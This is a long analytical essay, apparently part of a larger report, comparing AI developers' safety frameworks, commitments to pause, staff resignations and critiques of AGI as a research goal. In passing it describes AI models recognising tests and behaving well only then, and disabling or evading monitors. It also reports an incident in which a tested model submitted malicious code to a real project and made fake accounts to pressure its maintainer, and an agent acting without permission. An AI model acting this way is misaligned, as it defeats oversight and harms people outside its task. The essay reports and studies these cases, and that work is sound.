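Revenue explains the changes least well. Anthropic added its competitor clause when it was earning very little by industry standards, and delayed training when it was earning more than ever. Google DeepMind loosened its terms although its parent company earned most of its money from advertising. If Leike was right about the computing power, products did matter at OpenAI in 2024, but that was a dispute over resources, and OpenAI didn't change its pause terms until a year later.

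Competition explains these changes better. Each company weakened its commitments after rivals had caught up or come close, and all three revised their policies to take other developers' behaviour into account. The companies' explanations deserve some suspicion, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. But Anthropic promised delays when it was ahead, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted an excuse.

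The approach of AGI probably explains the timing of these changes. A promise to stop at a distant threshold doesn't constrain a developer until its models get near it. Two months before it first needed level 3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. It also openly chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A month before version 3.0 of the policy, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. By June, according to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

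The most likely explanation combines the two. The companies' promises became harder to keep as they neared the thresholds, and close rivals gave them a reason not to keep them. But the expectation that AGI is near also led Anthropic to delay training in November, so it doesn't always move a developer's safety practices in the same direction.

American politics may also help explain the changes. Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed their commitments in 2025, and Anthropic in 2026, after a new administration had begun to put competitiveness ahead of regulation. Anthropic named the political climate as a reason. But under the previous administration, OpenAI had already ended its Superalignment team and Anthropic had already written its competitor clause.

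It would be useful to check whether developers with goals other than AGI kept their conditions for halting development over the same period. NVIDIA and G42 both had such conditions. If they still do, that may only be because their models have never come near a threshold.

### What the companies added

Some safety practices expanded even as the promises to stop weakened. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it decides to go ahead largely because others would do so anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, rather than only the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy. If Anthropic heavily redacts the published version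 of a report on highly capable models, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review the report and may publish their criticism.

Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see it, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company.

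OpenAI has also expanded its testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index ranks it first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because it runs a broader set of tests and uses a wider range of outside testers. This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which developers first cut the safety work that no customer pays for. Customers don't pay for Risk Reports or bioweapons tests, yet both have grown. The companies have become less willing to promise delays, which would lose them time to a rival.

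The law has replaced part of what the companies gave up. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months and informed later laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it doesn't require them to promise to pause, and they can decide what goes into their frameworks and change them later if they publish the changes and their reasons.

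The fines for breaking a framework may even discourage such promises. Version 3.0 came out less than two months after the law took effect, but there is no direct evidence that the two are connected, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Whether safety staff should leave

Several people who worked on these problems have given up on changing the companies from inside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). Goertzel evidently describes the same resignation, without naming the researcher, and adds that the researcher had worked at both companies and thought people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

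David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Robinson's complaint deserves some weight because he was responsible for describing OpenAI's precautions to the public. But people who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, so a few departures can't show what most safety staff think.

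On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. An argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports this advice. Mowshowitz argues that even Anthropic's safety practice is woefully inadequate, so raising other companies to its standard isn't worth speeding up the race. If that is right, a talented safety researcher who makes Anthropic more successful may be adding to the danger. The argument also applies to researchers who move from one frontier company to another. Leike and Coxon both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, where Coxon reached much the same conclusion about Anthropic.

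The case for staying at an AI developer depends on how much safety staff can influence there. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Safety staff do much of that work, and if the most worried people leave, less worried people will do it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. Someone with those views could reasonably want to stay until the models become more dangerous.

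Resigning can also have influence because it attracts attention. Public concern about AI surged after Coxon left, and Amodei published his call to slow down within about two weeks, although nobody has shown that the resignation prompted it. But a researcher can resign only once, and can then no longer read the company's unredacted Risk Reports or report a breach of its policy from the inside.

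## Testing the claim on developers that changed course or reject the race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have pursued AGI throughout their histories, so they can't show what happens when a company adopts that goal or rejects it. Meta and Microsoft adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025. Mistral's leaders play down AGI, while Safe Superintelligence works on nothing else. If a focus on AGI weakens safety practice, Meta should have become less careful after adopting this goal, and Mistral should be more careful than its rivals. If it strengthens safety practice, the opposite should be true.

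### Meta's lower transparency score

Meta's transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, but the company rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026.

Meta's new goal can't explain most of the fall in its transparency score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases the score on Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, three months before Zuckerberg's post on personal superintelligence. Stanford HAI notes that Meta never published a technical report for the model. Some of the secrecy could be more recent, because Meta wrote its own submission to the index and may have decided after July what to leave out.

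The researchers also rewrote many of the indicators between the two editions, and the average score fell from 58 to 40. The table shows the six developers whose changes Wan and colleagues report.

| Developer | Main goal in early 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Other | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | AGI | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | AGI (DeepMind) | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | AGI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
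| Meta | Other | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Other | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The smallest fall and the two largest all belong to developers with other goals, so a developer's goal predicts little here. Mistral's fall is partly due to a change in method. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile Mistral's from public information. Meta submitted a report both times, so this change doesn't explain its fall.

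Amazon never adopted AGI as its main goal, so it has no before and after to compare. Still, its steady score shows that a large technology company could avoid a fall like Meta's under the new indicators. But Amazon wasn't especially open. According to Stanford CRFM, it earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

### Meta's new safety framework

Meta's rise in the AI Safety Index is better evidence about its new goal. The December 2025 edition is a reasonable baseline even though it came out after Meta adopted that goal, because Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that its evidence on Meta's testing still concerned Llama 4. Meta's grade rose only from D to D+ in July, but that was enough to pass xAI and Z.ai, which had each received a D in December. Both also did worse in July, which widened Meta's lead.

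In April 2026 Meta replaced its first safety framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which begins with the aim of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone. Meta already tracked the dangers of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new framework adds loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, and can't feasibly regain that ability.

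Meta doesn't try to list every harm that might follow. It concentrates on two safeguards that would have to fail in many such disasters:

- Testing before release could fail if new abilities appear faster than staff can check them, or if a model recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts.
- Monitoring during use could fail if a model disables its monitors, or adapts its behaviour so that they notice nothing.

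Meta also promised to publish a report on each new frontier model, with test results, safeguards and its reasons for release. The first is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). The version dated 28 April came nearly three weeks after Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

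But the new framework is also less strict. For models that reach the "High" risk threshold, Meta changed the instruction from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Three months later, it had a model at that threshold. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the model was high-risk before safeguards, and that Meta released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework may have worked as intended, since Meta found a danger and acted on it, but Meta ran the process and judged its own safeguards.

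Several things besides the new goal could have caused these changes. The Future of Life Institute says that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. Zuckerberg stayed in charge, but some of the people under him changed along with the goal, which makes the goal's effect harder to isolate. Muse Spark is also more capable than Meta's earlier models, so the company had more to test.

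Still, Meta wrote its first rules on loss of control nine months after it declared superintelligence its goal. We would expect this if the goal makes a company think about the danger. Like the three leading developers, Meta increased its preparations for a catastrophe but weakened its promises about stopping.

There is little sign so far that Meta neglected everyday harms to do this. Its framework excludes harms that unfold gradually or that people could repair, and leaves them to other teams and processes. Meta says it also tested Muse Spark for violence, child safety violations and criminal misuse. Meta's D- for current harms mostly reflects problems that began before it changed course, and nobody has shown that it moved staff away from work on everyday harms.

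### xAI's warnings and its record

xAI is evidence against the claim that fear of AGI makes developers careful. Its founder, Elon Musk, has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company launched Grok 4, its new flagship, that July without the model card that is standard in the industry.

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with numerical limits, which most of its rivals' frameworks lack. Under the framework, xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls these limits nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe.

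xAI broke the policy almost at once. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that Grok Code Fast 1 violated its terms soon after publication. xAI apparently considered coding agents outside the scope of its concern about loss of control, but the honesty limit had no exception for them.

Former xAI staff say the company had little interest in safety. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI for wrongful dismissal. Kim claims xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder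 who led research and safety, left in February 2026, by which time half the founding team had gone.

The State of New Mexico has since sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the company ignored warnings from staff. Courts have yet to test these accusations, and people who left xAI on bad terms may exaggerate. But their accounts are consistent with the index, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

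Racing could explain some of this. Former employees complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams take bigger risks when each team knows only its own capability. But if Musk sees safeguards as censorship, he might have removed them even from a chatbot built purely for entertainment. In that case, Musk's politics would explain xAI's record better than its ambitions.

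xAI's documentation has improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for malicious use and loss of control, and for abilities that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. By then, California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to publish a report when they released a new frontier model, so the card says little about what xAI would do by choice. It also refers to a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", whereas the index's reviewers worked from the August 2025 policy, so they may have graded xAI on outdated rules.

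The reviewers still found serious gaps. xAI provided no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and had no procedure for holding back a model that breached a threshold. In September 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, the company launched Grok 4.7 with "safety upgrades", according to the headline of *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). The next edition may show whether the upgrades matter.

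xAI's purpose is still hard to classify. The company has merged with SpaceX, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) use the new name SpaceXSI. If "SI" stands for superintelligence, xAI belongs more clearly among the AGI-focused developers, which would make their average safety record worse.

### Mistral

Mistral's record counts against blaming poor safety practice on the pursuit of AGI. Its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, yet the company finished last of the nine in the index. It has published neither a safety framework nor a strategy for existential risk. It also did worst on both Stanford tests of harmful output, so it hasn't compensated by concentrating on everyday safety.

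Like xAI, Mistral seeks military customers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral presents its defence work as a matter of European sovereignty and disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems. A company could have good reasons to sell to European armies, but disclaiming responsibility for deployment leaves the customers to prevent misuse.

Mistral's lack of concern about AGI may not be the cause of its low grades. It is far smaller than Google or OpenAI, and thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive. But size is a poor excuse for failing to publish who decides whether to release a model, which costs almost nothing. Mistral also competes with the AGI-focused developers for customers, and that competition can give a company a reason to do less safety work even if it doesn't believe that the winner will build AGI.

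The institute's criteria describe all the companies it grades as aiming for AGI or superintelligence. If that is true of Mistral, it resembles DeepSeek, which wants AGI but does little to prepare for it. If Mistral has other goals, it is still much less transparent than IBM, scoring 18 for transparency to IBM's 95. Either way, playing down AGI doesn't by itself make a company safer.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

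Microsoft wants superintelligence but says it won't race for it. In November 2025 it set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who runs Microsoft's AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and calls for very capable AI that remains subordinate to people.

Suleyman proposes limits on what Microsoft will build:

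- Systems would tend to specialise in a field such as medicine or energy, instead of trying to beat people at everything. Suleyman expects narrower systems to be easier to control.
- They would have limited autonomy.
- People would have to be able to understand how the systems communicate. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, explains that this means ordinary language, and not the columns of numbers that models use internally.
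- Microsoft would give up some capability if it had to choose between capability and control.

The main example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. It can be extremely useful without being able to write malware or run a company. If most of the benefits of superintelligence come from systems like this, a developer could pursue those benefits without taking the worst risks.

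The limits are vague, however. Suleyman doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much, or what test result would make Microsoft stop. One of the proposed products, a companion that helps people learn, work and feel supported, isn't narrow. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman said that Microsoft is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, "and we should". In his own essay, he warns that people would have to contain such a system forever, and admits that nobody has a reassuring answer for how to do it. A system that keeps improving itself may also be hard to confine to medicine.

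Some of the restraint may be good business. Albergotti thinks Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine, but points out that Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. They want software that can automate complex work without constant supervision, which also requires control. Microsoft can also wait, because it has a licence to use OpenAI's models until 2032, whereas Anthropic would lose much more by falling behind.

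Microsoft's conduct in 2026 doesn't show whether it meant what it said. Suleyman expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, which means late 2026 at the earliest. The institute's 2026 index doesn't grade Microsoft. The company's scores of 18% for its safety framework and 3% from AI Lab Watch both date from before it changed course, so they can serve as a baseline. It would be good evidence of restraint if Microsoft weakened or held back a model because it couldn't control it, while a rival sold a stronger one.

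### Safe Superintelligence's decision not to sell

Safe Superintelligence should be the clearest test of a focus on AGI, because it has had no other business to confuse the result. It argues that having no products protects its research from short-term commercial pressure. Leike's complaint that products had pushed safety work aside at OpenAI lends some support to this argument. A company with no chatbot to run doesn't have to divide its chips between customers and safety researchers, and it can't harm the public through a product it hasn't released.

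The main argument against this approach is OpenAI's case for releasing weaker systems first, which is self-serving but reasonable. People who use a model for months find faults that its makers didn't think to look for. If Safe Superintelligence released nothing until it had built superintelligence, it would have to find those faults in the most dangerous system it had ever made. Keeping a model private also doesn't prevent theft or stop the model from causing harm inside the company.

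Safe Superintelligence's lack of products doesn't remove financial pressure either, because its investors will eventually want a return. If a rival builds superintelligence first, the company has no cloud or advertising business to fall back on, so it may feel that it has to hurry even without quarterly sales targets.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They have had no model to test or model card to read, METR's list includes no framework from the company, and the institute's index does not grade it. Avoiding products may also reduce a company's legal duties. California's law requires a published framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that sells nothing could train a very powerful model without having to publish a framework.

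The public record gives little indication of whether the company's safety work is excellent or almost non-existent. That may soon change, since the company was reportedly close to unveiling a language model in August 2026. The first useful evidence would be what it publishes about the model's dangers and whether it lets outsiders test the model before unveiling it.

### Chinese developers under the same laws

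DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba operate under the same national laws, and none has published a safety framework. Comparing them with each other avoids some of the differences between countries that complicate comparisons with American companies.

Chinese rules require AI providers to register their algorithms, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content, record where training data came from, and make models refuse certain requests. Authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or revoke its licence. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with the binding rules. However, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks such as loss of control. Government guidance from 2025 calls for preventing loss of control that could threaten human survival, but it carries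 no penalties.

The companies' grades are higher for current harms, which the law covers in detail, than for risk assessment and existential safety, where it requires much less. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C- for current harms and DeepSeek a D-, while all three received an F in the other two areas. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership by the companies. So the law seems to have shaped what these companies do more than any ambition to build AGI has.

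All three have also signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments to prepare for security incidents and disclose their models' limits. One reviewer called such commitments "generic". Reviewers also described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That may be too harsh on companies that rely more on regulators than on published promises, but the public can't check what a company has agreed to in a private conversation with a regulator.

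The companies do differ. At the end of 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a strategy for existential risk. By mid-2026 it said it had one but hadn't published it. It also has a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, though they work on immediate problems such as users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

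Of the three companies, DeepSeek had the strongest claim to an AGI goal and the lowest overall score. This slightly favours the view that a focus on AGI weakens safety, or at least does not improve it. But DeepSeek disclosed less to the institute than Z.ai did, and when the institute chose its companies, before DeepSeek released V4, none of DeepSeek's models were among the ten most capable. DeepSeek also did better than Alibaba on transparency, so even in this small comparison the ranking depends on the practice.

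### The cases against the predictions

The table shows what each view predicts for these developers. The last column gives the view that fits better and the main reason for doubt.

| Case | If a focus on AGI weakens safety | If it strengthens safety | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta after July 2025 | Less testing and looser rules | More preparation for catastrophe | Added loss-of-control tests and public reports, but softened its rules on stopping | Strengthens testing and weakens promises to stop; new laws and staff may explain both |
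| xAI | Cuts corners to catch up | Acts on Musk's warnings | Released Grok 4 without a model card, broke its own policy and fell to seventh | Weakens, unless Musk's dislike of safeguards is the cause |
| Mistral | More careful than AGI-focused rivals | Neglects catastrophic risk | Came last and published no framework | Strengthens, though Mistral is small and did badly on everyday harms too |
| Microsoft after November 2025 | Drops its limits to keep up | Holds back models it can't control | Proposed limits but also pursues self-improving AI | Undecided until its frontier models arrive |
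| Amazon | No change, because its goal stayed the same | No change, for the same reason | Transparency score fell by two points | Neither; useful only as a comparison for Meta |
| Safe Superintelligence | Hurries in private | Uses its freedom from products to be careful | No product by July 2026 and no framework on METR's list | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, compared with Z.ai and Alibaba | DeepSeek does worst | DeepSeek does best | DeepSeek had the lowest safety score but was more open than Alibaba | Weakens slightly; Chinese law explains more |

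## Weighing the critiques of AGI as a single goal

Comparing developers with one another can't show whether any of them should aim for AGI. Some critics think AGI is too vague an idea to guide research, or that companies talk about it mainly to gain money and influence. Others think AGI is a real prospect but so dangerous that developers should build something else. It matters who is right because these critics would ask developers to do different things about safety.

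### Six traps for researchers

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue in detail against AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say that AI researchers already fall into six "traps" when they choose their goals, and that talk of AGI makes each trap worse. They don't argue that AGI is impossible. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, by co-author Salvaggio (2025), supplied some of the examples in the table.

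| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | In a conversation between a journalist and a former White House adviser, AGI shrank from doing anything a person can do at a computer to replacing people in mentally demanding jobs, which Salvaggio says could describe a calculator |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts and loose experiments lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers treated a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
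| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices | Proposals to measure "universal intelligence" don't discuss which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide which goal wins, whatever its merit | OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, as if economic value were the only kind |
| Generality debt | Developers count on a system's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Some people accept rising energy use now because they hope AGI will solve the climate crisis |
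| Normalised exclusion | The people a technology affects, and experts in other fields, have no say in its goals | Trade unions have had little input on AGI, although its promoters expect it to transform work |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their goals much more specifically. They also recommend pursuing many goals in many ways, and distributing computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Finally, they recommend that users, people affected by AI, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data help choose the goals.

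The trap with the clearest consequences for safety is generality debt. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that this is hard for a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment. ChatGPT already has a milder version of the problem. OpenAI released it as a general assistant, and people confided in it about suicide, but the company did not make effects on mental health a standard part of its tests for new models until about three years later. A developer that followed the recommendations would decide what each model is for, test it for those uses, and ask parents or doctors what could go wrong.

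Bad science can also weaken safety tests. One study of dangerous capabilities measured models' persuasiveness partly by whether they could get someone to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

The illusion of consensus probably does less damage to safety, because safety frameworks don't depend on reaching AGI. Developers can test for the particular abilities in their thresholds without agreeing on what AGI is. Their safety policies therefore already have some of the specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want.

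### Why developers might still want general systems

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think a better definition of AGI would help enough, because the word now carries so much hype, though they concede that attempts such as DeepMind's levels of AGI might avoid some of the traps. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and adopting it wouldn't change much at OpenAI, whose mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

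A better reply is that general systems bring benefits that narrow ones can't. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, they wrote that OpenAI's general model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas. A developer working through a list of specific goals might never have included this problem. General models also save work, since a programmer can now build a translation app with little effort.

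This is a good argument for general models but a weaker one for making AGI the goal. IBM sells general language models without aiming for AGI, although its models are far less capable than OpenAI's. Developers could also keep the generality and reduce the debt by testing new uses as they appear. Incident records could show how serious the debt is. If most serious harms come from uses the developer never tested, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right about the danger. If they come mainly from uses that developers tested but misjudged, more specific goals would help less.

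### The 77% who put risk and benefit first

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, and most of the rest were in Asia and Europe.

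Critics of AGI most often cite the finding that 77% of respondents prioritized an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" when designing AI, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes this as a significant lack of consensus on AGI as the primary goal. That is fair, but the wording of the options exaggerates the opposition to AGI. Hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and every AGI-focused developer would say it wants both an acceptable balance and AGI.

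The same survey included a question about halting AGI research until people can fully control the resulting systems. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Many of the 77% therefore seem to want more careful AGI research rather than an end to it.

It is also unclear how many people the 77% represents, because respondents could choose which topics to answer on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and only 31% on robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered on AGI, the true sample could be well under 475, and it would overrepresent people with strong views on the subject.

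The survey also found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents answered before the advances of 2026, so this is a poor guide to what researchers think now. It would be more useful to ask developers' own staff how long a delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, because their answers would show how they weigh reaching AGI sooner against reducing risk when the two conflict.

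### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection. They think reaching AGI wouldn't matter much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Companies have to build products around a new technology, retrain their staff and reorganise work before it has much effect.

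*AGI is not a milestone*, another of their essays from 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed the world almost at once. AGI has no agreed threshold, and its effects would depend on what people did with it. A company's declaration that it had built AGI would therefore be "not an actionable event" for businesses, governments or people working on safety.

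Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability (how well it solves tasks) from its power (how much it can change the world). However capable a system becomes, people can choose whether to let it spend money, run experiments or control a power grid. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes capability and power, because it includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials.

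If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer that focuses on AGI will put too much of its safety work into the model and too little into how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from a scam, so training can't make it refuse only the scams. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the scam whoever wrote the message. For AI that acts by itself, they recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system access only to what it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit.

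They expect the market to reward much of this work. Waymo was more careful with its driverless cars than Uber and Cruise were, and it did better. But they admit that social media companies neglected safety without losing their customers, partly because it is hard to prove that a social network caused a particular harm. Chatbots may be more like social media than driverless cars, since a family that blames a chatbot for a suicide has to show how months of private conversation affected the person.

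### How the theory looks in late 2026

AI has advanced enough since early 2025 for a fair test of these claims. The claim that AGI isn't a clear milestone has held up well. By November 2026, AI had passed several points that might have counted as AGI, and people still disagreed about whether it had arrived. Some prominent commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI in April 2025. Aaronson reported that AI had since written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a result about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Yet in November 2026, according to Digg, Shane Legg still put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at only 65%.

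The economic effects have been slow too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

The critiques' claims about safety have held up less well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could give attackers an advantage over defenders, and that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Schools, hospitals and power grids are especially exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer strengthening these defenders to restricting models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones, but they accept that restrictions might help in the short run. To decide whether to restrict a model,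 a developer has to know what it can do before release, which is why developers test for dangerous capabilities.

A model can also cause trouble before it has any customers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the testers gave the model too much power. But their advice is harder to follow when people don't know what a model will do with its power, because they can then misjudge how much is safe.

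The most important doubt concerns AI that improves itself. *AGI is not a milestone* accepts that this could have sudden effects and recommends early warning systems for it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still considered the theory correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and was not very worried about self-improvement. Two months later, Amodei reported that it was starting across the industry. If it continues, the greatest danger may arise inside the developer's own company, where email filters and customers' slow adoption of AI offer no protection. The developer's rules on internal use would then matter more than any protections outside the company.

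Other writers take both sides of this dispute. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are many innovations away from superintelligence and treats self-improvement as an old science-fiction trope. That view is harder to maintain now that AI writes most of the code at these companies and proves theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates predictions about the direction of AI from predictions about how fast and how far it will go. A person can therefore expect AI to automate AI research without expecting it to transform the world within a few years. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI could spread slowly and still change human life more than any earlier technology.

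Narayanan and Kapoor have also made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI does much better at either, developers would have good reason to treat the ability itself as dangerous, because leaving people in charge of decisions offers less protection when AI can predict or persuade the people in charge.

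### Whether the word "AGI" helps people prepare

Even a vague goal can bring people together. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 agreed on nearly every practice for "AGI labs". Outside the industry, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), whose Global Risk Program works on threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, held a workshop on AGI. Waiting for a precise definition would have delayed both efforts.

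The scores for safety frameworks offer some support, since AGI-focused developers describe possible disasters more fully than other companies do. But the useful parts of those frameworks are specific. For example, a company can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon without believing that the model is a step towards AGI. The idea of AGI may have helped people think about these dangers early but still be a poor guide to when they should act. One way to check is to see whether companies that build equally capable models but never use the term start testing for the same dangers just as early.

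### Ideology

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym in the title: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in these movements hope that technology will greatly improve human beings or spread vast numbers of them through space. Gebru and Torres argue that these hopes come partly from twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by their supposed intelligence.

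Gebru and Torres also criticize researchers who worry about AGI. They think many AGI enthusiasts and many people who fear AGI picture the same future and disagree only about how to reach it safely. "Safety" may then come to mean protecting imagined future people while neglecting the people AI harms today. Gebru and Torres would rather developers build well-defined systems for particular purposes, which engineers know how to test.

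The history may be accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong about the risks. Someone who wants to live forever can still be right that AI could escape human control. The goal has also spread far beyond these movements to companies such as Meta and Alibaba, which seem to have adopted it mainly for commercial reasons. And the companies best prepared for catastrophe also have the best grades for current harms, which counts against a simple version of the argument.

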